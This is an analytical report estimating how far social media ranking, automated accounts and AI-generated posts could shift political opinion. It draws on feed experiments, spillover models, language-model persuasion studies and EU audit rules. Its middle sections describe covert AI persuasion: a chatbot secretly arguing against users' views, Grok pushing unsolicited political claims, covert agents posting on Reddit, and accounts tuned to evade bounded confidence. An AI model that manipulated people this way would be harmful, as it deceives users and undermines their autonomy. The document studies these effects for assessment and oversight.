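Meta's experiment with chronological feeds and the one on X both switched the algorithm off for people who were used to it, and neither found an effect on attitudes. Only the X experiment also switched an algorithm on. If a feed has most of its effect early and people keep following the accounts it led them to, removing it years later will change almost nothing. An analyst who used the Meta result to estimate the algorithm's total effect would then wrongly conclude that it had never influenced attitudes.

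Prior exposure could affect the like-minded-sources experiment in the same way. Nyhan and colleagues write that their design can't capture any effect Facebook had on people's opinions before the experiment began. They found no difference between recent and long-time users, which is some evidence against a slow build-up. But all of them were already users, so this comparison could also have missed an effect that occurred soon after people joined.

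The platforms also show very different amounts of politics. About half of the posts in the X experiment were political, while on Facebook political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw. At that rate, someone who sees 267 posts a day, the average in Nyhan and colleagues' control group, would see about 18 political posts, perhaps ten of them from like-minded sources. Reducing those ten by a third removes three or four posts a day. This is a low estimate, because Nyhan and colleagues' participants saw more politics than the typical user. Piccardi and colleagues, however, moved a median of 22 hostile posts a day, among people they had selected for having political posts in their feeds.

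The size of the effect also depends on which opinion is measured. Views on a recent investigation or a foreign leader are probably easier to change than party identification, which many people have held for decades. Affective polarization didn't change when Gauthier and colleagues switched the whole algorithm, but it did when Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to affect it. An optimizer with data on which posts influence a particular opinion could presumably shift that opinion more than one that changed the feed in general.

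Part of the disagreement may also be statistical. The interval for switching on X's algorithm starts at 0.04, close to the null results on Facebook. Small experiments with barely significant results tend to overestimate effects, because such results often reach significance only when chance inflates the estimate.

The longer trial didn't clearly have a larger effect. Changing rankings on three platforms for six months moved feelings between the parties by about as much as changing them on X for seven days. This would be expected if people are stubborn, since their opinions would soon reach a limit. The similarity could also be a coincidence, because the longer trial changed different posts and didn't change feeds on phones.

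### Effects that pass between friends

These experiments compare people whose feeds changed with people whose feeds didn't, so they leave out most of the spillover to others. A much older experiment on Facebook, reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012), measured that spillover separately. It tested a message encouraging people to vote in the US congressional elections of 2 November 2010. According to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, 98% of adult users who visited the site that day saw a "social message" at the top of their feeds. Users could click an "I voted" button, and Facebook told their friends when they did.

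Random assignment lets researchers estimate the message's direct effect by comparing people who received it with people who didn't, and its effect through friends by comparing people whose friends received it with people whose friends didn't. SciTechDaily reports estimates of about 60,000 additional votes from the direct effect and 280,000 from the effect through friends. The total of 340,000 is about 0.6% of the 61 million users.

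An ordinary trial would have found only the 60,000, or less than a fifth of the total. People in the control group also had friends who saw the message, so the friends' influence raised turnout in both groups and didn't show up in the difference between them. The same could happen in a feed experiment if participants pass their new opinions on to people in the control group. If they mostly influence people outside the experiment, the researchers never see the effect.

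Nearly all of the transmission in 2010 was between close friends, who were likely to know each other offline. The average user had about 150 Facebook friends but only about ten close ones. A model that gives every online contact equal weight would describe this process poorly, because most of those contacts had almost no influence.

The ratio of nearly five indirect votes to one direct vote may not apply to opinions. Most people approve of voting, and a friend's click on a button sets a clear example, while a friend's opinion on immigration may provoke an argument. The indirect total also sums very small effects across a huge number of friendships, so a slight error in the estimated effect of one friend would change it considerably. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found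 a significant increase in voting, even though voters in such elections already hear similar appeals from many sources.

### What the experiments haven't tested

X's algorithm ranked posts mainly for engagement, and the Meta and browser-extension experiments applied rules that people had written in advance, some of which aimed to reduce polarization. None of these feeds learned to move opinion by measuring users' opinions, trying different posts and keeping the ones that worked. The effects are therefore closer to a lower bound on how much a platform could move opinion than to an estimate of its full power.

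The ranking experiments also changed the feeds of very few people at once. Nyhan and colleagues' participants were about 0.01% of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States, so nearly all of their contacts kept their usual feeds. The voting message reached almost everyone, but it was a single message on a single day, and it promoted turnout instead of an opinion. Models are needed to estimate how much the effects of a changed feed would grow if a platform changed everyone's at once.

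The longest of these experiments lasted six months, which is too short to show whether people's starting opinions drift over years. All of the experiments also studied people who already had accounts. New users would be especially informative because researchers could observe them from their first day.

Ranking can also change what people post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from engagement ranking which messages spread and post accordingly, which gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. Experiments on a few thousand readers miss this effect because politicians, journalists and creators have no reason to adapt to a feed that hardly any of their audience sees. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because creators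 would then have a reason to write more constructive posts.

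## Generated posts and automated accounts

A platform could use a language model to write posts and run accounts that post and reply like ordinary users, instead of waiting for politicians and creators to adapt to its ranking. Outsiders can do both too, but they can't decide how many people see the posts.

### What generation adds in the models

Generated posts let a feed show opinions outside the range that users already post, but stubbornness often keeps the average opinion within that range. In a community whose opinions run from 0.3 to 0.6 and average 0.45, generated posts at 0.9 would eventually bring everyone to 0.9 under the DeGroot model. With a stubbornness of 0.2 and a feed weight of 0.05, they would raise the average only to about 0.54.

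An automated account that always expresses the same opinion is a fully stubborn participant. Suppose that such accounts express the same opinion as the feed's added posts and take a weight of b in everyone's updates from other contacts. The long-run share of the posts and accounts together is then

(g + b)/(θ + g + b)

When θ is 0.2 and g is 0.01, adding automated accounts with a b of 0.01 raises the share from 4.8% to 9.1%. Doubling g would do the same, so a platform gains nothing in this model by running accounts instead of adding posts. Accounts matter more to outsiders, who can't add posts to a feed directly. If users follow the accounts, the accounts' effect could also outlast a change in ranking, as with the activists' accounts on X.

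In bounded-confidence models, people ignore an account whose opinion is too far from theirs. Chen and Zaman (2025), in *Optimizing Influence Campaigns*, therefore simulate accounts whose posts start near their followers' opinions and move gradually. In simulations on real Twitter networks, these accounts could shift the average opinion and either reduce or increase polarization, and they did better than accounts that ignored bounded confidence. The paper also shows that a language model can write a post expressing a chosen point on the opinion scale. Nobody tested those posts on readers, so the size of the effect depends on the assumed strength of persuasion.

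That assumption also limits how fast an account can shift opinions. With the settings of Chen and Zaman's shadow-banning simulation, one post could move a follower by at most 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003. At that rate, an account would need 1,000 posts to move a follower by 0.3. Posting ten times a day, it would take 100 days, even if nobody else pulled the follower back.

### Persuasion in paid experiments

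Real text can be far more persuasive than that when people read it carefully. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models that argued for one side. Others read a single 200-word message instead, the condition closest to a post. The message moved opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved opinions by about 9.0 and 10.5 points.

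These shifts can be converted into feed weights. If the average reader starts at 50 and the message argues for 100, a shift of 6.1 points covers 12% of the distance, so g is 0.12 for one reading. This is 12 times the value in most of the earlier examples, but it applies to people in a paid survey with nothing else on the screen.

Newer models are also persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, a conversation with a model raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. In the second of two experiments, the average effect ranged from 12 points for Grok 4 to 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study measured all of these effects immediately after the conversation.

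Larger models may not be much more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training computation would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so a developer could gain more by training a model to persuade than by making it bigger.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies comparing AI with human persuaders disagreed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), with 6,923 people to persuade and models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

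| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI with human-length messages at human speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | about 13 to 14 |

The limited AI wrote about 55 words per message instead of 294, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. It did no better than the coached debaters. AI's advantage over skilled people therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can deliver, and a short post has little room for information. A platform would gain more from a language model's ability to write many posts cheaply than from any special skill at writing a single one.

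### Tailoring and distance

Tailoring messages to individuals makes them only slightly more persuasive. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models information such as a participant's initial opinion, reasons, age and party added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, which would raise g by about 5%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The two papers disagree about whether conversation increases persuasion, but their results on tailoring may be compatible, since few studies could detect a gain of less than half a point.

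Bounded-confidence models predict a much larger benefit, because a feed has to keep each message close to its reader's opinion. But in the 2025 experiments, people who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. An averaging model predicts this, and it is hard to reconcile with people accepting only a narrow range of opinions. People may still ignore distant opinions when they are free to scroll past them.

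### How long the effects last

One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial persuasive effect remained. In the 2026 study, which followed people for longer, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These figures don't fit a constant rate of return. Losing about 60% of the effect in a month means losing about 3% a day, which would leave almost nothing after ten months. Most of the effect seems to fade quickly while a small part lasts. A drift in starting opinions could produce this pattern. If nobody else influenced these people, a lasting effect of 15% would mean their starting opinions drift towards their current ones about a sixth as fast as their current opinions move back. The estimate is rough because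 it combines two studies with different models, and the interval for the later one is wide.

### When nobody asked for an argument

In one of the most realistic tests so far, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot for everyday use, and 3,160 US voters used it (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07). Some people in the comparison group then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

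The covert arguments came up in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered one. This rarity explains only part of the difference from the open conversation. Among people who did encounter a covert argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 for the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

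The table converts these results into feed weights. The conversion assumes that people in the UK experiments started at the midpoint of the scale, and that people in the US experiment started between half the scale and the whole scale away from the position the chatbot argued for.

| Exposure | Shift on a 100-point scale | Implied g |
|---|---|---|
| One 200-word message in a paid survey | 6.1 to 6.9 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
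| One conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 | 9.0 to 10.5 | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| One open conversation about basic income | about 12 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | about 1 | 0.01 to 0.03 in total |

The last row treats the whole eight weeks as one round. An analyst who applied the first row's value to every generated post would therefore greatly overestimate a feed's influence.

Unlike a chatbot, a feed can show anyone a post about basic income at any time, without needing an opening in a conversation. But its users can skip the post in a second. Chen and colleagues name the flooding of social media with generated content as an open question, and none of the experiments above put AI-written posts into people's ordinary feeds.

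Two experiments with human-written comments suggest what automated accounts could do. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), researchers paid Facebook to show posts that already had two comments from real users to people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The comments had the largest effect in conservative areas, where people engaged least with the posts to begin with. In a related survey experiment, both supportive and opposing comments made people look at the posts for up to 43% longer. Automated accounts could therefore increase a post's weight even by arguing with it, although more attention doesn't guarantee more agreement.

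In an experiment by Chmel and colleagues, following progressive-minded social media creators moved participants' policy attitudes to the left and increased their political engagement. The researchers encouraged participants to follow these creators, but an automated account would have to attract followers without that encouragement.

Documented cases outside planned experiments provide less evidence about opinion. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. This shows that a widely used system can push a political message at users who didn't ask about it, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether it persuaded them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics of covert AI agents in a discontinued field experiment. The paper cites work by University of Zurich researchers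 on AI-generated comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Even a large effect there would be weak evidence about feeds, because those users had asked for counterarguments.

### Attention, rivals and distrust

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that AI is unlikely to cause lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion, partly because most people will continue to see little political news. Limited attention lowers g directly. If a user reads one in 20 generated posts properly and ignores the rest, a weight of 0.12 per reading becomes an average of 0.006 per post shown. Repetition may not make up for this, since people who heard more of the covert arguments did not change their opinions any more than others did.

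Scarce attention is a bigger obstacle for outsiders than for a platform. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. Ranking determines much of a message's exposure, so a platform that wanted to move opinion would probably gain more by promoting an ordinary message than by generating a very persuasive one that few people see.

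Rival messages add the competing weight h and leave g unchanged. If one side posts at 1.0, the other posts at 0, and their weights are equal, a group that starts at 0.5 stays there. This could happen if two campaigns had equally good language models and equal reach. It is less likely if one of them owns the platform, because the owner can reduce h by showing the rival's posts to fewer people. The company that supplies the language model could have a similar advantage, since it can decide which positions the model will generate arguments for.

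People may also discount messages they distrust. If they gave a suspicious post half the usual weight, g would halve. But the evidence on what makes people suspicious is mixed. According to the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. In that study, the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt deceived (a correlation of 0.05), so they couldn't reliably tell when their partner was making things up.

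Training seems to help more than labels. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had played the part of a language model in training were less likely to give in to AI persuasion afterwards. People can also notice bias without training. The covert chatbot's users rated it as more biased than the comparison group rated theirs, and were about 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it less during the eight weeks, when the researchers were paying them to take part. On a commercial platform, dissatisfied users could leave, and g would fall to zero for those who did.

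## Estimating the control over one platform's users

In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on moved policy attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations (SD). Estimating control over all the platform's users from this figure requires assumptions about how opinions are distributed, who uses the platform and how strongly users influence one another.

### From a shift in opinion to people changing sides

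Suppose opinions on a law follow a bell curve, with the threshold between the two sides exactly in the middle. If everyone moves 0.12 SD towards "yes", the 4.8% of users who started less than 0.12 SD below the threshold cross it, so support rises from 50% to 54.8%. The raw results of the experiment were similar, with differences of 4.7 to 7.4 percentage points on individual political questions.

The result depends on the assumption that users' opinions follow a bell curve. If users instead form two camps, centred 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the threshold, few people are near the middle and only 1.4% change sides. Moving the threshold has less effect on how many people cross it, but it can determine whether the shift produces a majority. With a bell curve and initial support of 45%, the same shift would bring support to 49.8%, just short of a majority.

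The estimate also depends on the experiment's conditions. Gauthier and colleagues included only people who said they used X at least several times a month, and they expect smaller effects among less active users. The 0.12 figure comes from the 24% of participants who started on the chronological feed. Using it for everyone assumes that the other 76% would respond just as strongly to a new lean in their ranking. If only the 24% responded, about 1.2% of all users would change sides. Imperfect compliance is a smaller problem, since about 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed and correcting for the others gave very similar results.

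### From users to the whole population

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults between January and June 2026 and found that 18% use X. If 4.8% of X users change sides and nobody else does, that is about 0.9% of US adults. This estimate is probably too high, because Pew's figure includes people who use X only occasionally.

Facebook reaches 70% of adults, so the same effect there would make about 3.3% of all adults switch sides. But no experiment has found an effect of that size on Facebook.

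### Adding spillover

The experiment missed most of the spillover between users. The Friedkin-Johnsen model estimates how much that spillover would add if a platform changed everyone's feed.

Let D be the distance between the average user's opinion and the opinion in the added posts. As before, c is the remaining weight, 1 − θ − g. Each user gives a fraction w of this weight to their own current opinion and the rest to their contacts.

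1. If only one user sees the added posts, their contacts' opinions stay almost the same. The user's long-run shift, a, satisfies a = gD + cwa, so a = gD/(1 − cw).
2. If everyone sees the posts, the feed's long-run share is g/(θ + g), so the shift, b, is gD/(θ + g).
3. Dividing b by a gives the spillover ratio:

b/a = [1 − (1 − θ − g)w]/(θ + g)

With θ = 0.2, g = 0.01 and w = 0.5, the ratio is 0.605/0.21, or about 2.9. The shift of 0.12 SD becomes 0.35 SD, and the share of users who change sides rises from 4.8% to 13.5%. (The ratio applies to the shift, not to the percentage.)

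The ratio can also be written as

1 + (weight given to other people)/(θ + g)

Slower updating reduces all the weights in this fraction by the same factor, so estimating the ratio doesn't require telling stubborn people from slow updaters. For example, both estimates of θ from the student discussion groups imply a ratio of about 1.2. The colour game implies a ratio of about 2.

For a rough comparison with a real platform, the 2010 voting message on Facebook had an estimated total effect 5.7 times its direct effect.

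The calculation so far treats X's users as a closed group, but most people they know don't use X. Suppose that users and non-users are equally stubborn and mix at random, so that only 18% of a user's contacts see the changed feed. The ratio for users then falls to 1.35, and 6.4% of them change sides instead of 13.5%. Users also influence non-users, 1.7% of whom change sides. In total, about 2.6% of adults change sides, more than half of them non-users, compared with 2.4% if users influence only one another.

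### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at θ = 0.2, g = 0.01, w = 0.5 and a single-user effect of 0.12 SD. It treats users as a closed group.

| Change | Shift if everyone's feed changes | Users who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 SD | 13.5% |
| θ = 0.8 | 0.13 SD | 5.3% |
| θ = 0.1 | 0.61 SD | 22.8% |
| θ = 0.05 | 1.06 SD | 35.5% |
| θ = 0.01 | 3.06 SD | 49.9% |
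| w = 0.9 | 0.17 SD | 6.6% |
| w = 0 | 0.57 SD | 21.6% |
| Only 2 rounds in seven weeks | 0.15 SD | 6.1% |
| Only 7 rounds in seven weeks | 0.28 SD | 11.0% |
| Feed pushes half as hard | 0.17 SD | 6.9% |
| Feed pushes three times as hard | 1.04 SD | 35.0% |

Stubbornness (θ) changes the estimate most, mainly because its plausible range is so wide. If each input is only halved or doubled, the strength of the push matters slightly more. The estimate is 6.9% when the push is halved and 25.5% when it is doubled, compared with 8.2% when θ is doubled and 22.8% when it is halved.

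The strength of the push accounts for the feed's goal, since a feed designed to change opinions might push harder than X's did. Three times the measured effect would be 0.36 SD, the same as the effect of a single open conversation with a chatbot on opinions about basic income, though nobody has shown that a feed can have an effect that large.

The rows for 2 and 7 rounds show opinions at the end of the seven weeks, when influence has had little time to spread. If the feed stayed on, opinions would keep changing. With 2 rounds in seven weeks, 15.9% of users would eventually change sides. This is more than 13.5% because the experiment would have ended before the direct effect was complete.

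The feed weight g needs a separate check because it has to be consistent with D and the measured effect. If opinions average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.2, the most extreme posts are 2.5 SD from the average user. With a g of 0.01, such posts would move a single user by only 0.04 SD, a third of the measured effect. Matching the experiment takes a g of about 0.03, which lowers the result from 13.5% to 12.6%. The correction is larger when people are very open. With a θ of 0.01, the table shows a shift of 3.06 SD, which is impossible if the posts are only 2.5 SD away. A g that matches the experiment gives a shift of 1.78 SD, and 46% of users change sides.

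### Low, middle and high cases

The low and high cases use 0.04 and 0.21 SD, the ends of the experiment's 95% interval. The low case also uses the stubbornness and self-weight values from the student groups.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on a single user | 0.04 SD | 0.12 SD | 0.21 SD |
| Stubbornness, θ | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Self-weight, w | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spillover ratio | 1.2 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
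| Shift if everyone's feed changes | 0.05 SD | 0.35 SD | 1.06 SD |
| X users who change sides | 1.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| The same people as a share of US adults | 0.3% | 2.4% | 6.4% |

All three cases assume the Friedkin-Johnsen model, opinions that follow a bell curve centred on the threshold, a closed group of users and a feed that pushes everyone in the same direction. They don't form a confidence interval. The high case combines a large direct effect with low stubbornness, and it falls to 29% of users if posts can be at most 2.5 SD from the average opinion. The middle case falls to about 5% if users form the two camps described above.

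In the middle case, the feed could reverse a 52% to 48% majority among all US adults if the people who changed sides were as likely to vote as everyone else. In the low case, it could reverse only a nearly tied vote.

### Trials that would test the estimate

The spillover ratio is the least tested part of the estimate, and an assessor could measure it by randomizing whole communities. Everyone would get the new feed in some communities, a few scattered people would get it in others, and nobody would get it in the rest. Comparing those few people with their neighbours gives the single-user effect, and comparing fully treated communities with untreated ones gives the whole-population effect. The ratio is the whole-population effect divided by the single-user effect.

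The communities need to be fairly separate. In the middle case, if users gave 10% of their contact weight to people outside their community, the trial would measure a ratio of 2.4 instead of 2.9. At 30%, it would measure 1.8. Towns or language groups would therefore work better than random sets of accounts.

Such a trial also needs many communities, because people in the same community tend to have similar opinions. Suppose differences between communities account for 5% of the variation in opinion and researchers survey 100 people in each. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.35 SD requires about 8 communities with the new feed and 8 without it. Detecting a shift of 0.12 SD with the same probability requires about 65 of each.

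A platform could measure how the effect develops over years by keeping a holdout group on the old feed when everyone else gets a new one. But if the holdouts were scattered across the network, the comparison would miss most of the spillover, because their contacts would influence them. In the middle case, the holdouts' opinions would move two thirds as far as everyone else's. The platform would measure a difference of about 0.12 SD between the groups, although the new feed had moved most users by 0.35 SD. Holding out whole communities would avoid most of this error.

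Simulations can be used when nobody can run a trial, but they offer weaker evidence. Pisani and colleagues apply each change to a random fraction of the users in their model of Italian Twitter and raise that fraction to see how the effects grow. The model reproduces monthly differences in retweeting well (a correlation of 0.86 with the real data) and differences in audience segregation less well (0.61). It predicts only what people see and share, so we can't use it to estimate a spillover ratio for opinions.

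An assessor can also study changes that a platform has already made for everyone. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares the share of political posts in people's feeds after ranking changes with the share forecast from earlier data. A similar comparison of opinions would include spillover, but the assessor could mistake the effect of an election or a war for the effect of the feed.

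### What audits can show

The European Union has the most relevant legal tools. Its Digital Services Act has special rules for platforms that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), these platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks from their algorithms, including risks to "civic discourse and electoral processes". They must also commission independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

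The published assessments don't contain the numbers this estimate needs. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that the documents don't show whether companies are keeping users safe. They traced four topics through the reports of 12 services: guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. Auditors sometimes reject a company's reasoning. For example, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

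Regulators have also begun to challenge ranking itself. In November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main feed breaks the DSA by repeatedly showing users similar videos on subjects such as sadness and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that EU officials called this their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The case concerns mental health, and TikTok can still contest the finding.

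The DSA also requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) state that platforms should present this option on equal terms with the profiled feed and stop profiling users while it is on. A feed optimizer would then lack much of the personal data needed to choose posts for their effect on each user. The users who choose this option aren't a fair comparison group, though, because they may differ from those who don't.

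Outside auditors don't need a platform's permission to measure what its feed shows. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* found 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarizing content in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. The algorithmic feed also showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used the feeds of real Twitter users and found that the algorithm concentrated attention on fewer accounts, especially Elon Musk's. Such findings can show what a feed favors, but not how it affects users' opinions.

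### What data researchers can get

Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts. To get internal data, they must first convince a national regulator that they meet several conditions. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator responsible for most of the large platforms, lists these conditions. They include being independent from commercial interests, keeping the data secure and requesting only the data necessary for the research.

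The route to internal data opened in October 2025 and has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). One team applied on the first day and was rejected after about 80 working days. Its application failed five of the seven criteria, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026).

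Public data has also become harder to access. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025 for breaching the DSA. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access to data and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

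The most useful internal data would be the results of platforms' A/B tests, which compare versions of a feed on different groups of users. Weller said that researchers had asked for these results when the EU was drawing up the access rules. Such tests could narrow the range for the single-user effect if the platform also surveyed users' opinions. Researchers would learn little about spillover from them if, like the experiments on X and Facebook, the tests treated scattered users. The right of access covers only data that a platform already holds, so researchers who want a trial on whole communities still need a platform willing to run one.
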